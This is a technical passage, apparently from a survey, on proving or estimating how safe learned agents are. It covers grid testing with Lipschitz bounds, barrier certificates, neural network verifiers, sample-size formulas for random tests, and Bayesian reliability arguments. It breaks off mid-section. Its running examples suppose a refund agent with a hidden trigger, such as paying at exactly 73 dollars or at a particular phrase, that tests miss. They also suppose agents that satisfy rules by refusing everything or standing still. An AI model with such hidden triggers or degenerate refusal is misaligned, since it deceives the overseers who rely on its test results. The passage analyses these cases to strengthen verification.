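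Customers' messages, unlike amounts of money, have no obvious distance between them. Adding the word "not" to a message is a small edit, but it should often change the answer completely.

### How many tests a grid needs

Suppose a state can be any combination of d measurements between 0 and 1, and the distance between two states is the largest difference in any one measurement. If L is 10 and the tested margins all exceed 0.5, ρ = 0.05 is small enough. Each test then covers a d-dimensional cube with sides of 0.1, so the grid needs ten points per dimension, or 10^d in total.

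| Dimensions | Tests if margins exceed 0.5 | Tests if margins exceed only 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 400 |
| 6 | 1 million | 64 million |
| 20 | 10²⁰ | about 10²⁶ |

At a million tests per second, 10²⁰ tests would take about three million years. Rearranging the points can't reduce the number of tests needed, because each small cube fills only 10^−d of the volume.

A test with a larger margin covers a larger region. With the same L, a margin above 5 at the centre would let a single test cover the entire cube. A tester can therefore start with a coarse grid and refine it only where margins are small. How many tests this avoids depends on the agent, and an agent that often comes close to breaking the rule still needs many.

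### From single steps to endless runs

These guarantees concern one decision at a time. Applying the covering argument directly to long runs works badly because differences between two runs can grow. If one step can multiply the distance between two states by 1.5, twenty steps can multiply it by more than 3,300, so the grid would have to be that many times finer in every dimension.

A barrier certificate avoids this by turning a rule about endless runs into conditions on single steps. It is a function B that assigns a number to each state. Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Verification of DNN-Controlled Systems*, use three conditions, where s′ is the state that follows s under the agent's policy and λ is a constant above 0 and at most 1:

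- B(s) ≤ 0 for every initial state s.
- B(s) > 0 for every unsafe state s.
- B(s′) ≤ (1 − λ) · B(s) for every state s.

The third condition ensures that if B is at most zero now, it is at most zero after the next step. So if B starts at or below zero, it stays there, and the run never reaches an unsafe state.

A robot should stay in its lane. Its state x is its position in metres relative to the centre, between −2 and 2. It starts within 0.5 metres of the centre, and 1.5 metres or more from the centre is unsafe. The robot halves its distance from the centre at every step, but the tester knows only that one step multiplies the distance between any two states by at most 1.5. The tester chooses B(x) = |x| − 1 and λ = 0.5, which satisfies the first two conditions. For the third, the margin is 0.5 · B(x) − B(x′), and its Lipschitz constant is at most 0.5 + 1.5 = 2. The tester places the robot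 at ten points, from −1.8 to 1.8 metres in steps of 0.4, and lets it take one step from each. The margin is 0.5 every time, which exceeds Lρ = 2 · 0.2 = 0.4, so these ten single-step tests prove that the robot never leaves its lane.

*Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (Samari, Abate and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods that do this without the system's equations. The tester chooses a general form for B, such as a polynomial with unknown coefficients, and records one step from each grid point. An optimiser then looks for coefficients that satisfy the conditions at all these points with as much slack as possible. If the slack is at least Lρ, the conditions hold everywhere. If the optimiser finds no suitable B, the system may still be safe.

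Some of these methods make a certificate easier to find by allowing B to rise by up to a small amount c at each step. If B is at most η in the initial states and at least γ in the unsafe ones, the guarantee then holds only while the number of steps is below (γ − η)/c.

Agents that choose from a list of actions need extra care here too, because the next state jumps whenever the chosen action changes. Near a tested state, the agent can choose any action whose score at that state is within 2Kρ of the highest. The tester can restore the guarantee by checking the third condition for each of those actions. Noisy sensors also add work. In Zhi and colleagues' setting, the policy sees the true state plus a sensor error, so the third condition must hold for every combination of state and error. With an error in each of four measurements, the tester must cover eight dimensions instead of four.

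### What the tester must know about the environment

The method works without the system's equations, but the tester needs a valid Lipschitz constant for the combined behaviour of agent and environment. The tester must also be able to put the system into any chosen state and run it for one step. This is easy in a simulator but slow, expensive or dangerous with a real vehicle, so Samari and colleagues consider the approach suitable mainly for simulators. They add that almost all the work they survey on safety certificates assumes that the tester can measure every state variable directly. If the starting states are chosen at random, the number of samples still grows exponentially, and the guarantee holds only with high probability.

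Stronger assumptions about the environment can greatly reduce the number of tests needed. If the environment is linear, with 20 state variables and 5 inputs, as few as 25 consecutive steps recorded without noise can determine its equations exactly, provided the inputs vary enough. If a system is monotone, meaning that it preserves the order of its states, one run can bound many others. But these assumptions describe the environment, and a neural-network policy is usually neither linear nor monotone.

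A tester who knows the system's equations can also avoid covering the entire state space. In *Certifiable Reachability Learning Using a New Lipschitz Continuous Value Function*, Li, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained a small drone to overtake another on the way through a gate. The problem has 12 state variables, so a grid with ten points for each would require a trillion tests. Their method instead uses the Lipschitz constant of the known equations to check, during the flight, whether all states near the current one can safely reach the gate. The guarantee allows for uncertainty of up to 0.1 m/s² in the other drone's acceleration and applies only to the set of states that the method has checked.

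### Why an estimated constant proves nothing new

Testers who do not know the Lipschitz constant often estimate it from samples. They divide the difference between two outputs by the distance between the two inputs, repeat for many pairs, and take the largest ratio. The covering argument needs an upper bound on the constant, but this estimate is a lower bound because no pair can give a ratio larger than the true constant.

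More data does not fully solve this problem. *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* (2026) explains that samples that leave out any part of the input space cannot provide an upper bound, because the steepest change may be in the missing part. They can only support a lower bound at a chosen level of confidence. *Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2025) also describes the estimate from sampled pairs as a lower bound, but suggests it as a simple option for the first step of its certification procedure. *Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees* (2025) assumes that the tester knows a valid constant and calls this reasonable because many estimation methods exist. Its guarantees are deterministic if the constant is valid, but estimating the constant does not ensure that it is.

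More elaborate estimators have the same limitation. *Lipschitz Interpolation* (2023) uses the smallest constant consistent with the data so far, which approaches the true value only as the data grow without limit. *Data-driven verification and synthesis of stochastic systems via barrier certificates* (2021) describes fitting a distribution from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, to the observed slopes. The fitted maximum can exceed every slope in the sample, but the method assumes that unseen slopes follow the same pattern as the observed ones.

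Estimating the steepest slope can also take more samples than the number of tests the estimate is supposed to support. *Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation* (2019) analyses a worst case in which the steepest slope occurs at a single point, and the sampler has to hit that point's neighbourhood twice, on opposite sides. For d dimensions and a tolerance δ, the number of samples its bound requires grows as (1/δ)^(2d−1), apart from a factor that depends on d. With δ = 0.1 and six dimensions, this term is 10¹¹, while the grid needs a million tests.

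Suppose the refund agent refuses strangers every amount except 73 dollars. None of the 50 tests includes that amount, so the scores look smooth and the estimated constant is small. Using this constant, the covering argument leads to the false conclusion that the agent refuses 73 dollars. The tester has assumed that the scores never change faster between the tests than the rate estimated from them, which is as hard to check from outside as the original uniformity hypothesis.

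### Getting the constant from the weights

Someone who has the network's weights can prove an upper bound on its Lipschitz constant. Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, illustrate this with a tiny network:

output = r(4x₁ − x₂) + 2 · r(x₂ − x₁)

Here r(z) is the ReLU, a function common in neural networks that equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Each of the two terms corresponds to one hidden neuron, and the distance between two inputs is the sum of the absolute differences in x₁ and x₂.

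The standard method bounds each layer separately and multiplies the results. Increasing x₁ by 1 changes the inputs of the two neurons by 4 and 1, a total of 5. A change of 1 in the second neuron changes the output by 2, so the bound is 5 · 2 = 10. The true constant is 4, because the neuron that reacts most strongly to x₁ has the smaller effect on the output. Badings and colleagues account for each neuron's effect on later layers, which lowers the bound to 6. They also use the fact that a ReLU is the average of two simpler functions, and with both techniques the bound is exactly 4.

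In deeper networks the overestimates multiply, and computing the exact constant is intractable in general. In Badings and colleagues' experiments, their method computed a bound in 0.2 seconds. A specialised solver took 0.5 seconds to produce its first bound, which was 40% larger on average, and it usually needed more than 100 seconds to find a better bound than theirs.

Designers can also restrict the weights during training. Cirrincione and Fagiolini (2026), in *Learned Lyapunov Certificates for Safe Residual Reinforcement Learning on Euler–Lagrange Systems*, limit how much each layer can stretch its input in a network that forms part of a stability certificate for a robot arm. This bounds the certificate's slope without sampling, but the bound is about 600, which they call conservative. In the unit cube, with margins just above 0.5, L = 600 would require 360,000 tests in two dimensions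 and nearly 5 · 10¹⁶ in six, which is too many to run.

### Neural certificates in practice

Badings and colleagues use their bounds to prove that a policy in a partly random environment reaches a goal without first entering an unsafe state, with at least the probability p that the specification requires. They start from a certificate V, a function of the state that is never negative. V is at most 1 in the initial states and at least 1/(1 − p) in the unsafe ones, and its expected value falls at every step until the run reaches the goal. Since V starts at 1 or below, the probability that it ever reaches 1/(1 − p) is at most 1 − p. A higher probability would put its expected value above 1, which is impossible if the expected value only falls.

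For p = 99.9999%, V has to rise from 1 to a million between the initial and the unsafe states, so its Lipschitz constant must be very large. Badings and colleagues instead train a network to represent the logarithm of V, which only has to rise from 0 to about 14. In one calculation for p = 99.99%, this allows a grid more than 60 times coarser in each dimension.

A learner and a verifier then take turns. The learner trains the certificate and adjusts the policy. The verifier checks the conditions on a grid, with a safety allowance proportional to

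K = L_V · L_f · (L_π + 1)

where the three constants belong to the certificate, the environment and the policy. The last factor is there because a shift in the state affects the next state both directly and through the agent's action. If a grid point fails, the verifier either refines the grid around it or sends it back to the learner as a counterexample. The final proof applies to the adjusted policy, not to the one that the learner received.

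The policy and the certificate each had three hidden layers of 128 neurons. Badings and colleagues ran each problem with ten random seeds and a 30-minute limit, except for a preliminary four-dimensional experiment.

| State dimensions | Problem | Highest p verified | Average time | Seeds that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Linear system | 99.9999% | 42 s | 10 of 10 |
| 2 | Linear system, harder layout | 99.9999% | 175 s | 9 of 10 |
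| 2 | Pendulum | 99.9999% | 137 s | 10 of 10 |
| 2 | Collision avoidance | 99.9999% | 137 s | 10 of 10 |
| 3 | Triple integrator | 99.9999% | 454 s | 10 of 10 |
| 3 | Planar robot | 99.99% | 400 s | 9 of 10 |
| 4 | Preliminary experiment | 99.99% | up to 90 min | 5 of 10 |

Without the two improvements, the procedure could not verify the harder linear system even for p = 80%. The improved version makes it feasible to verify very high probabilities, but the dimension of the state space still limits it, as one would expect from the counts for the unit cube.

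The initial policies in the table were smooth partly by design, because their training penalised large Lipschitz constants. When Badings and colleagues started from policies trained without this penalty, the method still worked in most cases. Longer training for reward tended to make verification slower, and for some policies trained for a million steps, verification exceeded the time limit. A tester therefore can't assume that ordinary training will produce a policy smooth enough to verify.

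### Checking a whole region at once

Grid points are unnecessary if a program can analyse every input in a region at once. The simplest way to do this is bound propagation, in which the program starts with an interval for each input variable and calculates an interval for each neuron, layer by layer.

In the tiny network from earlier, x₁ and x₂ lie between 0 and 1, and the rule is that the output must not exceed 5. The first neuron's input, 4x₁ − x₂, lies between −1 and 4, so its output lies between 0 and 4. The second neuron's output lies between 0 and 1. The network's output is therefore at most 4 + 2 · 1 = 6. Because this bound is above 5, it doesn't show whether the network obeys the rule. The true maximum is 4. The calculation overestimates it because the two neurons can't reach their largest outputs together, since the first does so when x₁ is 1 and the second when x₁ is 0.

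Splitting the region at x₁ = 0.5 lets us prove the rule. If x₁ is at most 0.5, the same calculation gives an upper limit of 2 + 2 · 1 = 4. If x₁ is at least 0.5, it gives 4 + 2 · 0.5 = 5. Both halves satisfy the rule, so the whole region does. This method, called branch and bound, keeps splitting undecided regions until it proves the rule or finds a violation.

Each region that passes is proven to be a uniformity class, because the calculation covers every input in it. The tester also doesn't need a single Lipschitz constant for the whole network, which would have to allow for the steepest change anywhere.

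Satisfiability solvers search for a counterexample. They translate the network and the negation of the rule into logical and numerical constraints, then look for an input that satisfies them all. If none exists, the rule holds throughout the region. Each ReLU creates two cases, because its input is either positive or not. A network with 384 ReLUs therefore has up to 2³⁸⁴ combinations, or about 10¹¹⁵, although a good solver can usually exclude large groups at once.

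Marzari and colleagues note that this problem is NP-hard, roughly because ReLUs can compute the "and" and "or" of a logical formula. A method that quickly verified every network could therefore quickly decide whether any given formula has a solution, and nobody knows a fast way to do that. This is a worst-case result, so a verifier may still handle a particular network quickly. But branch and bound can need exponentially many splits, and in practice a verifier may run out of time without an answer. Modern tools reduce the number of splits by replacing plain intervals with linear bounds, which capture how neurons depend on the same inputs. They can also split on whether a particular neuron is active instead of splitting the input region.

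### From safe decisions to safe runs

A proof about every input in every region may cover only single decisions, and a series of permitted decisions can still end in a collision. A rule for single steps prevents this only if someone has already worked out which states make a collision unavoidable. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car approaching an obstacle too fast to stop.

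To verify whole runs, a program has to pass sets of states through the policy and the environment in turn. At each step, it encloses all possible next states in a slightly larger set so that it misses none, and the excess accumulates. If each step enlarged the set by an unnecessary 10%, the set would be more than a hundred times too large after 50 steps and would probably overlap with unsafe states that the agent never reaches. The analysis is also slow. Zhi and colleagues cite an earlier method that could take 50 minutes to analyse seven steps.

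Kresse and colleagues use controllers that divide the state space into finitely many boxes and take a single action in each, so the policy's action is known exactly throughout a box, though it may jump at the edge. Ordinary gradient-based training can still produce such a controller. The verifier computes the reachable boxes step by step, and it can stop if the new set lies entirely inside the previous one and no run so far has touched an unsafe state. No later step can then reach anything new, so the proof covers runs of any length. For the lane-keeping robot, the initial interval from −0.5 to 0.5 shrinks to between −0.25 and 0.25 after one step, so the verifier can stop there.

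If verification fails, the method traces the problem back to earlier boxes and changes only the actions there. It repaired controllers for three simulated control problems. The proof requires a reliable way to enclose everything the environment might do. A controller that fails verification may still be safe, because the enclosing sets may be too large. No algorithm can decide safety exactly for every system that combines continuous motion with discrete decisions.

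### The policies that verifiers can handle in 2026

Checking single decisions is now a mature field with an annual competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part, with 16 regular and nine extended benchmarks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the next edition, which again compared how fast the tools were and how well they scaled. The competition's specification format expresses limits on a network's inputs and outputs, which is what a rule for one step needs. According to Marzari and colleagues, existing tools can therefore check such rules directly on trained policies.

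Proofs about whole runs cover much smaller problems. The policies that Badings and colleagues verified have 384 hidden neurons and roughly 33,000 weights. Even at that size, half of the attempts in four dimensions failed. All but one of the non-probabilistic tools that Marzari and colleagues list check only single steps. Only one entry in their list covers transformers, the type of network behind most language models. It can prove that an output is robust to small changes in the input, but Marzari and colleagues do not consider it ready for trained policies.

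## What do passed random tests prove, and how many are needed?

Verifiers can prove rules about whole runs only for small policies, and a grid of tests becomes too large after a few dimensions. Random testing has neither limit. The tester draws situations at random, runs the agent in each one and counts the violations. The number of runs needed does not depend on the size of the agent's network, its number of states or the dimension of its inputs, and the method also works for agents that choose their actions at random. But the tester can only estimate how often the agent breaks the rule, and cannot prove that it never does.

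### The chance of missing a violation

Suppose the agent violates the specification in a fraction r of all runs. The tester draws each situation independently from the same distribution and resets the agent before each run. By the same reasoning as in Hamlet and Taylor's formula for random tests, N runs all pass with probability

(1 − r)^N

An agent that wrongly pays out in one conversation in a thousand passes 100 test conversations with probability 0.90, 1,000 with probability 0.37, and 2,995 with probability just under 0.05. To exclude a rate of r at 95% confidence, the tester therefore needs enough runs to bring (1 − r)^N down to 0.05, which means

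N ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − r)

| Violation rate to exclude | Runs without a violation, 95% confidence | Runs without a violation, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million | about 4.6 million |
| 1 in a billion | about 3 billion | about 4.6 billion |

A handy approximation is that N passed runs exclude rates above 3/N.

A single failure weakens the bound considerably. The tester must now find the rate at which zero or one failures in N runs would have a probability of 0.05:

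(1 − r)^N + N · r · (1 − r)^(N−1) = 0.05

One failure in 2,995 runs raises the bound on the failure rate from 1.0 to about 1.6 in a thousand. To rule out a failure rate of one in a thousand, a tester needs about 4,740 runs if one fails and about 6,300 if two fail.

The tester has to fix these numbers in advance. A tester who keeps going until 2,995 runs in a row have passed will eventually succeed with almost any agent. An agent that fails each run with probability 1 in 1,000 will reach such a streak after about 19,000 runs on average.

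### What the bound means

The 95% means that if the agent's rate were above one in a thousand, at most 5% of such test series would pass. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) points out that this is very different from a 95% probability that the rate is low enough. That probability would also depend on how plausible a low rate was before the tests.

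A shop with 10,000 conversations a day could lose money in up to ten of them every day and still be within the bound. An agent that fails once in 10,000 conversations passes all 2,995 tests with probability 0.74, so the tests will probably miss its fault.

Random testing is also wasteful when the tester could try every possible input sequence. The refund agent that pays at the sixth *ask* in a row fails on one of the 64 possible sequences of six inputs. Running all 64 will expose the fault, while random sequences of that length take 191 runs to do so with 95% probability. Random tests are useful when there are infinitely many situations or too many to run.

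### Replacing the exhaustive test set

*A Theory of Probabilistic Functional Testing* (Bernot, Bouaziz and Le Gall) connects this calculation to the exhaustive test set. The tester wants to check that a formula φ(x) holds for every x in a countable domain D, such as all finite sequences of inputs. They choose a probability distribution µ that is "complete", meaning that it gives every element of D a probability above zero. For the refund agent, µ could pick each input by a coin toss and end the sequence with probability 0.1 after every input.

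The formula then holds everywhere if and only if, with probability 1, it holds for every draw in an infinite random series. If it fails for some x that has probability w under µ, the probability that N draws all miss x is (1 − w)^N, which shrinks towards zero as N grows. An infinite random series can therefore replace the exhaustive test set.

A tester has to stop after finitely many draws. If F is the set of inputs on which the formula fails, a (µ, ε, α)-validation is a procedure that supports the statement

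µ(F) ≤ ε, with a probability of at most α of being wrong.

N passed tests drawn from µ are enough for a (µ, ε, α)-validation if N ≥ ln(α)/ln(1 − ε). For ε = 0.001 and α = 0.05, that means 2,995 tests. The notation includes the test distribution µ, which a figure such as "99.9% reliable" leaves out.

Bernot and colleagues let µ differ from ordinary use. They suggest mixing several distributions, with weights that vendor and client negotiate, so that exceptional cases such as alarms get enough tests. But if only half the tests come from ordinary use, the bound for ordinary use is twice as high, because all the failures might lie in that half.

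They also built a tool that generates inputs that meet a rule's conditions. A rule about sorted lists, for example, is hard to test by drawing random lists and discarding the unsorted ones, because only one of the 3.6 million orderings of ten different numbers is sorted. The tool instead constructs a sorted list one number at a time.

The theory's bound on the failure rate when k tests fail is slightly too optimistic, because it uses the probability of exactly k failures rather than k or fewer. For one failure, it gives about 4.5/N, while the exact bound is 4.7/N. Bernot and colleagues also interpret α as the largest share of clients who would find a bug if each repeated the N tests. This doesn't follow, because if the failure rate were exactly ε, 95 clients in 100 would find one.

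### The link with learning theory

How many examples does a learning program need before its model is reliable? Leslie Valiant's theory of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning answers this with almost the same calculation. Suppose the learner chooses from a finite set H of possible models and picks one that fits all m examples. A particular model that is wrong on more than a fraction ε of cases fits them all with probability at most (1 − ε)^m. The probability that any such model does so is at most |H| times as large. To keep it below δ, it is enough to have

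m ≥ (1/ε) · (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))

If developers choose a single agent before testing, |H| = 1. With ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, the formula then gives 2,996 tests, one more than the exact calculation. The term ln|H| matters when developers use the same tests to choose among many agents. If they save 1,000 versions during training and deploy one that passes, they need about 9,900 tests for the same guarantee, because any of the 1,000 could be a bad version that passes by luck.

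Walkinshaw, Foster and colleagues use the formula to decide when a test set is adequate in *Bounding Random Test Set Size with Computational Learning Theory* (2024). They start from Budd and Angluin's idea of judging a test set by the model a learner infers from it. But inferring a program's whole behaviour is usually too hard. Even finite-state machines are not PAC-learnable without extra assumptions, because random examples are less informative than the questions a learner chooses in L*. The researchers therefore model only which parts of the code the tests execute.

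The example program classifies triangles and has 16 blocks of code. The model records whether all, only some or none of the tests execute each block, so there are 3¹⁶ possible models, or about 43 million. With ε and δ both at 0.1, the formula gives 199 tests. In the trial, one block, which handles equilateral triangles, did not run until test 112.

The guarantee is about how thoroughly the tests have explored the code, not whether the code is correct. It is of little use for a neural network, which typically executes the same instructions on every input, so one test covers all the code regardless of what the agent does.

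### Statistical model checking

Statistical model checking uses simulated runs to estimate the probability that a property holds, and reports a confidence interval. *PyDSMC* (Gros, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2025) provides a tool that does this for neural agents in any environment that uses Gymnasium, a standard programming interface for training such agents. The tool needs no formal model of the environment. For each run, it resets the environment, lets the agent act until the run ends, and records a number, such as 1 if the agent reached its goal and 0 if it did not. The average over all runs is the estimate.

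The user can fix the number of runs or the computing time and accept the resulting precision, or set a target precision and let the tool run until it reaches that target. By default, the tool stops when the error is within 5% of the estimate at 95% confidence.

Gros and colleagues call a statistical method sound if at least 95% of its nominal 95% confidence intervals contain the true value, whatever that value is. The usual methods, which assume that averages follow a bell curve, meet this standard only approximately and can fall well short of it for some true values. The tool uses them by default because they are familiar and need fewer runs, but Gros and colleagues recommend sound methods for safety-critical applications.

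One of their own results shows why. An agent had to cross a grid without hitting moving obstacles. Using a standard method, the tool's estimate of the collision probability met its precision criterion after 1,000 runs, with a reported interval of 0.0 to 0.0. If no run fails, the sample has no spread, so this method produces an interval of zero width. But 1,000 runs without a collision exclude only rates above about 3 in 1,000. The Clopper–Pearson method, an exact method for proportions, avoids this error.

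The agent reached its goal in only 49% of runs, and the runs were long. Gros and colleagues conclude that it often stood still until time ran out, much as a refund agent can obey every rule by refusing every request.

They also compared separate test runs with training curves, which plot the agent's average reward during training. Researchers often report these curves as the agent's performance, but the curves also include the effects of deliberate exploration and the results of earlier policies. In the examples, the curves mostly lay outside the confidence intervals from the test runs, and the agent at the curve's peak performed well below the best available agent.

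Estimating a violation rate precisely takes far more runs than ruling out a high one. At 95% confidence, estimating any probability to within 0.001 takes about 1.8 million runs using Hoeffding's inequality, a general and sound method, whereas 2,995 runs without a violation are enough to rule out rates above 0.001.

### Making rare violations less rare

A simulator lets the tester produce dangerous situations more often than they occur in use and correct for this afterwards, a method called importance sampling. If situation x has probability p(x) in use and q(x) in the tests, each failure in x counts with weight p(x)/q(x). The weighted average is an unbiased estimate of the failure rate in use.

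Suppose one customer in 10,000 keeps asking after several refusals, and the refund agent gives in to 1% of these customers. Its rate of wrongful payments is then one in a million. The tester makes half of the simulated customers persistent and weights each failure with such a customer by 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. Among 10,000 test conversations, about 50 will fail, and the estimate is 50 · 0.0002/10,000, or one in a million. Ordinary sampling would need a million conversations to produce one failure on average.

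The tester has to know how common persistent customers are, since an error in that figure carries over directly to the estimate. The simulated customers must also behave like real ones. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, note that such methods typically require validated simulation models or similarly detailed information.

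Above all, the tester has to guess where the failures are. If this agent also pays every customer who asks for exactly 73 dollars, the new tests are less likely to reveal that failure because they include only half as many ordinary customers. When no test fails, importance sampling gives no better general bound than ordinary sampling. Each weight is a situation's probability under ordinary sampling divided by its probability in the new tests. Both sets of probabilities add up to 1, so some situations must have a weight of at least 1, and the undetected failures may be among them.

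Another approach, splitting, divides the path to a violation into stages. The simulator saves runs that come close to a violation and starts many copies from there. If six stages each have a probability of 0.1, the tester can estimate each from a thousand runs and multiply the results to get one in a million. Splitting requires a measure of closeness and a simulator that can resume from a saved state, and it doesn't help with an agent that behaves normally until a particular phrase makes it pay.

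### Why testing alone cannot show very low rates

Civil aircraft designers often have to meet a limit of 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. In 1993, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test software to a similar standard, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour mission. On average, a tester would wait 10¹⁰ hours, or more than a million years, for a single failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would still be 114 years.

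Butler and Finelli examine several ways around this. Faster testing works for software that rarely makes decisions. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, all the tests take 16 days. But a flight controller handles about ten inputs a second, so the tests would run at normal speed and again take a million years.

Testers can also repair each fault they find and extrapolate the fall in the failure rate. Butler and Finelli fitted such a trend to one experimental program and found that testers would have to remove 23 bugs before the predicted failure rate was low enough. Even if the trend held, finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

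Redundancy can make failures much rarer if the programs fail independently. Suppose a system follows the majority of three separately written programs, each of which fails once in a million executions. With independent failures, two would fail together only about three times in a trillion executions. However, Knight and Leveson's experiment with 27 versions of a program found far more simultaneous failures than independence would predict. Showing that a particular set of programs almost never fails together requires the same impossibly long test as before.

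Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by a Bayesian route, in which the tester starts with a probability distribution over possible failure rates and updates it after the tests. For a tester who starts with no relevant knowledge, they derive

P(no failure in the next t hours | no failure in the past t₀ hours) = t₀/(t + t₀)

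After a system has run for 1,000 hours without failing, the chance that it will run another 1,000 without failing is one half. To have an even chance of running the next billion hours without failure, it must first run a billion hours without failure under test.

In a later article, *"Validation of ultra-high dependability…" – 20 years on*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) stress that they never set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. The limit depends on the system and the budget, and faster computers have raised it. If a simulated conversation with the refund agent cost one cent, three billion would cost 30 million dollars. But as the number of tests grows, other doubts become more important, such as whether the simulator and the oracle are right. More runs won't reveal a kind of wrongful payment that the oracle can't detect.

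### Adding evidence from before the tests

Testers usually know something about a system before they test it, and Bayesian methods let them use that knowledge. But a full prior distribution contains much more detail than anyone can justify, and when tests produce few or no failures, the result depends heavily on that detail. Zhao and colleagues address this with conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only a few beliefs, and the method finds the least favourable prior distribution consistent with them.

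Suppose the assessor is confident to degree θ that the failure rate is at most ε, an ambitious engineering goal, and wants to show that it is below a less demanding limit b. In the worst case, the rate is either exactly ε, with probability θ, or b. After n runs without failure, the assessor's confidence that the rate is below b is then at least

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ]

For a goal of one in 100,000 and a limit of one in 10,000, the formula gives these numbers:

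| Confidence in the goal before testing | Runs without failure for 95% confidence in the limit |
|---|---|
| 50% | about 32,700 |
| 75% | about 20,500 |
| 90% | about 8,300 |
| 94% | about 2,100 |

The ordinary calculation, which uses no prior evidence, gives about 30,000 tests. Under this cautious method, strong prior evidence therefore greatly reduces the number of tests needed, but weak evidence doesn't reduce it at all.

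The same formula applies to autonomous vehicles. To show that a vehicle causes fewer than one fatal event per 100 million miles, roughly the rate for human drivers in the United States, the ordinary calculation requires about 300 million miles without a fatal event. An assessor who is already 90% confident that the vehicle is a hundred times safer than this target requires needs about 75 million. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) also concludes that high prior confidence could make the required mileage feasible.

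This reply weakens Littlewood and Strigini's argument but doesn't refute it, because they had already asked where such strong beliefs could come from. A good record with similar products provides limited support for them. If nothing else is known and n earlier products all met the requirement, the probability that the next one will is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is only 90% after eight successes. It is also unclear when two programs are similar enough to count. Zhao and colleagues accept that nobody can currently prove the learned parts of a vehicle correct. They expect much of the prior confidence to come from simpler safety subsystems, which engineers can verify by conventional methods.

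### Steps in a run are not separate tests

The law (1 − r)^N requires independent runs. The steps of a long run can't each be counted as a test, because errors in a run can compound, so failures tend to occur together. For example, a vehicle that drives into fog may make a series of mistakes. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, describe several causes of this clustering: similar inputs often trigger the same fault, a first failure can corrupt the program's internal state, and conditions may become steadily harder.

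They use a model with two numbers, the overall probability x that a step fails and the probability λ that a failure follows another failure. In this model, a success is followed by a failure with probability

(1 − λ)x/(1 − x)

Let x be one in a thousand and λ be 0.9, so that failures come in bursts of ten on average. The probability that such an agent gets through 2,995 consecutive steps without failing is 0.74, compared with 0.05 if the steps were independent. The tester would need about 30,000 steps to reach the confidence that 2,995 independent steps would give. Since λ is usually unknown, the safe practice is to count each complete run as one test and reset everything between runs.

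Separate runs may still be related in ways the tester has overlooked. Salako and Zhao let the assessor assign a probability to this and find that a long series of passes can then reduce confidence, because an implausibly perfect record may mean that the tests are too easy or that the oracle is missing failures. If the assessor also allows that the software might be fault-free, confidence levels off instead of falling. An assessor who starts 70% confident that the software is fault-free and 5% confident that the results are positively correlated can never get above about 93% confidence from passed tests alone.

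The record also has to distinguish between kinds of failure. Salako and Muhammad consider a monitor that can stop an autonomous vehicle and can fail either by braking unnecessarily or by missing a real danger. They show that a log that only counts failures can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even if the assessor tries to use it cautiously. Deciding what counts as a failure is also hard, since a safe outcome after braking doesn't show that the braking was necessary.

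### When the count has to start again

Retraining produces a different policy, so the old runs are not samples of its behaviour. Even a repair meant to fix a single fault can introduce a worse one. Littlewood and Strigini see no way to gain high confidence in a repair except to run the software for a long time without the repair causing a failure. A developer who retrains the refund agent after every failed test therefore needs 2,995 new runs for the final version.

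A change in the operational distribution has the same effect, even if the agent stays the same. The agent that gives in to 1% of persistent customers makes one wrongful payment per million conversations when one customer in 10,000 is persistent. If customers learn that persistence works and one in ten tries it, the rate rises to one in a thousand. In general, if new conversations replace a share d of the old ones, the violation rate can rise by almost d. Replacing 1% of the conversations can thus raise a bound of one in a million to about one in a hundred.

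Zhao and colleagues propose a way to keep some of the old evidence. They treat the failure rates before and after the change as two unknowns and ask the assessor how the two are related, for example how confident the assessor is that the new version is at least as safe. The old runs then count as evidence only to the extent that this belief is justified. For small updates, Zhao and colleagues assume an unchanged rate as a first approximation, arguing that a safety subsystem without learned parts may keep the vehicle's overall failure rate low and stable while the learned parts change.

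## Do learned agents satisfy the assumptions?

Experiments are needed to show whether trained agents satisfy uniformity and regularity, and whether they meet the same mix of situations in use as in the tests. Some of the evidence concerns weaknesses that arose in ordinary development. Other evidence comes from agents that researchers built to have a weakness, which proves that such agents can exist but not that training tends to produce them.

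### A wall that the tests miss

*An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) studies agents in which a language model writes a program that predicts how the environment responds to each action. A planner then tries many action sequences on this program and takes the first action of the best one. Before the program is used, it must pass an acceptance test in which its predictions match the real environment, within a small tolerance, at every step of 40 runs with random actions. The test checks only the program, but the agent's policy depends on both the program and the planner.

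In the simplest environment, a cart starts near the middle of a track, and the agent pushes it left or right for 80 steps. The agent gets a small reward at position −6 and further left, and one about three times as large at position 12 and further right. A wall in front of the larger reward stops the cart. Aguilar Martín first used a hand-written program that is exact except for omitting the wall.

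Random pushes seldom carry the cart far, so the test is less likely to reveal a more distant wall:

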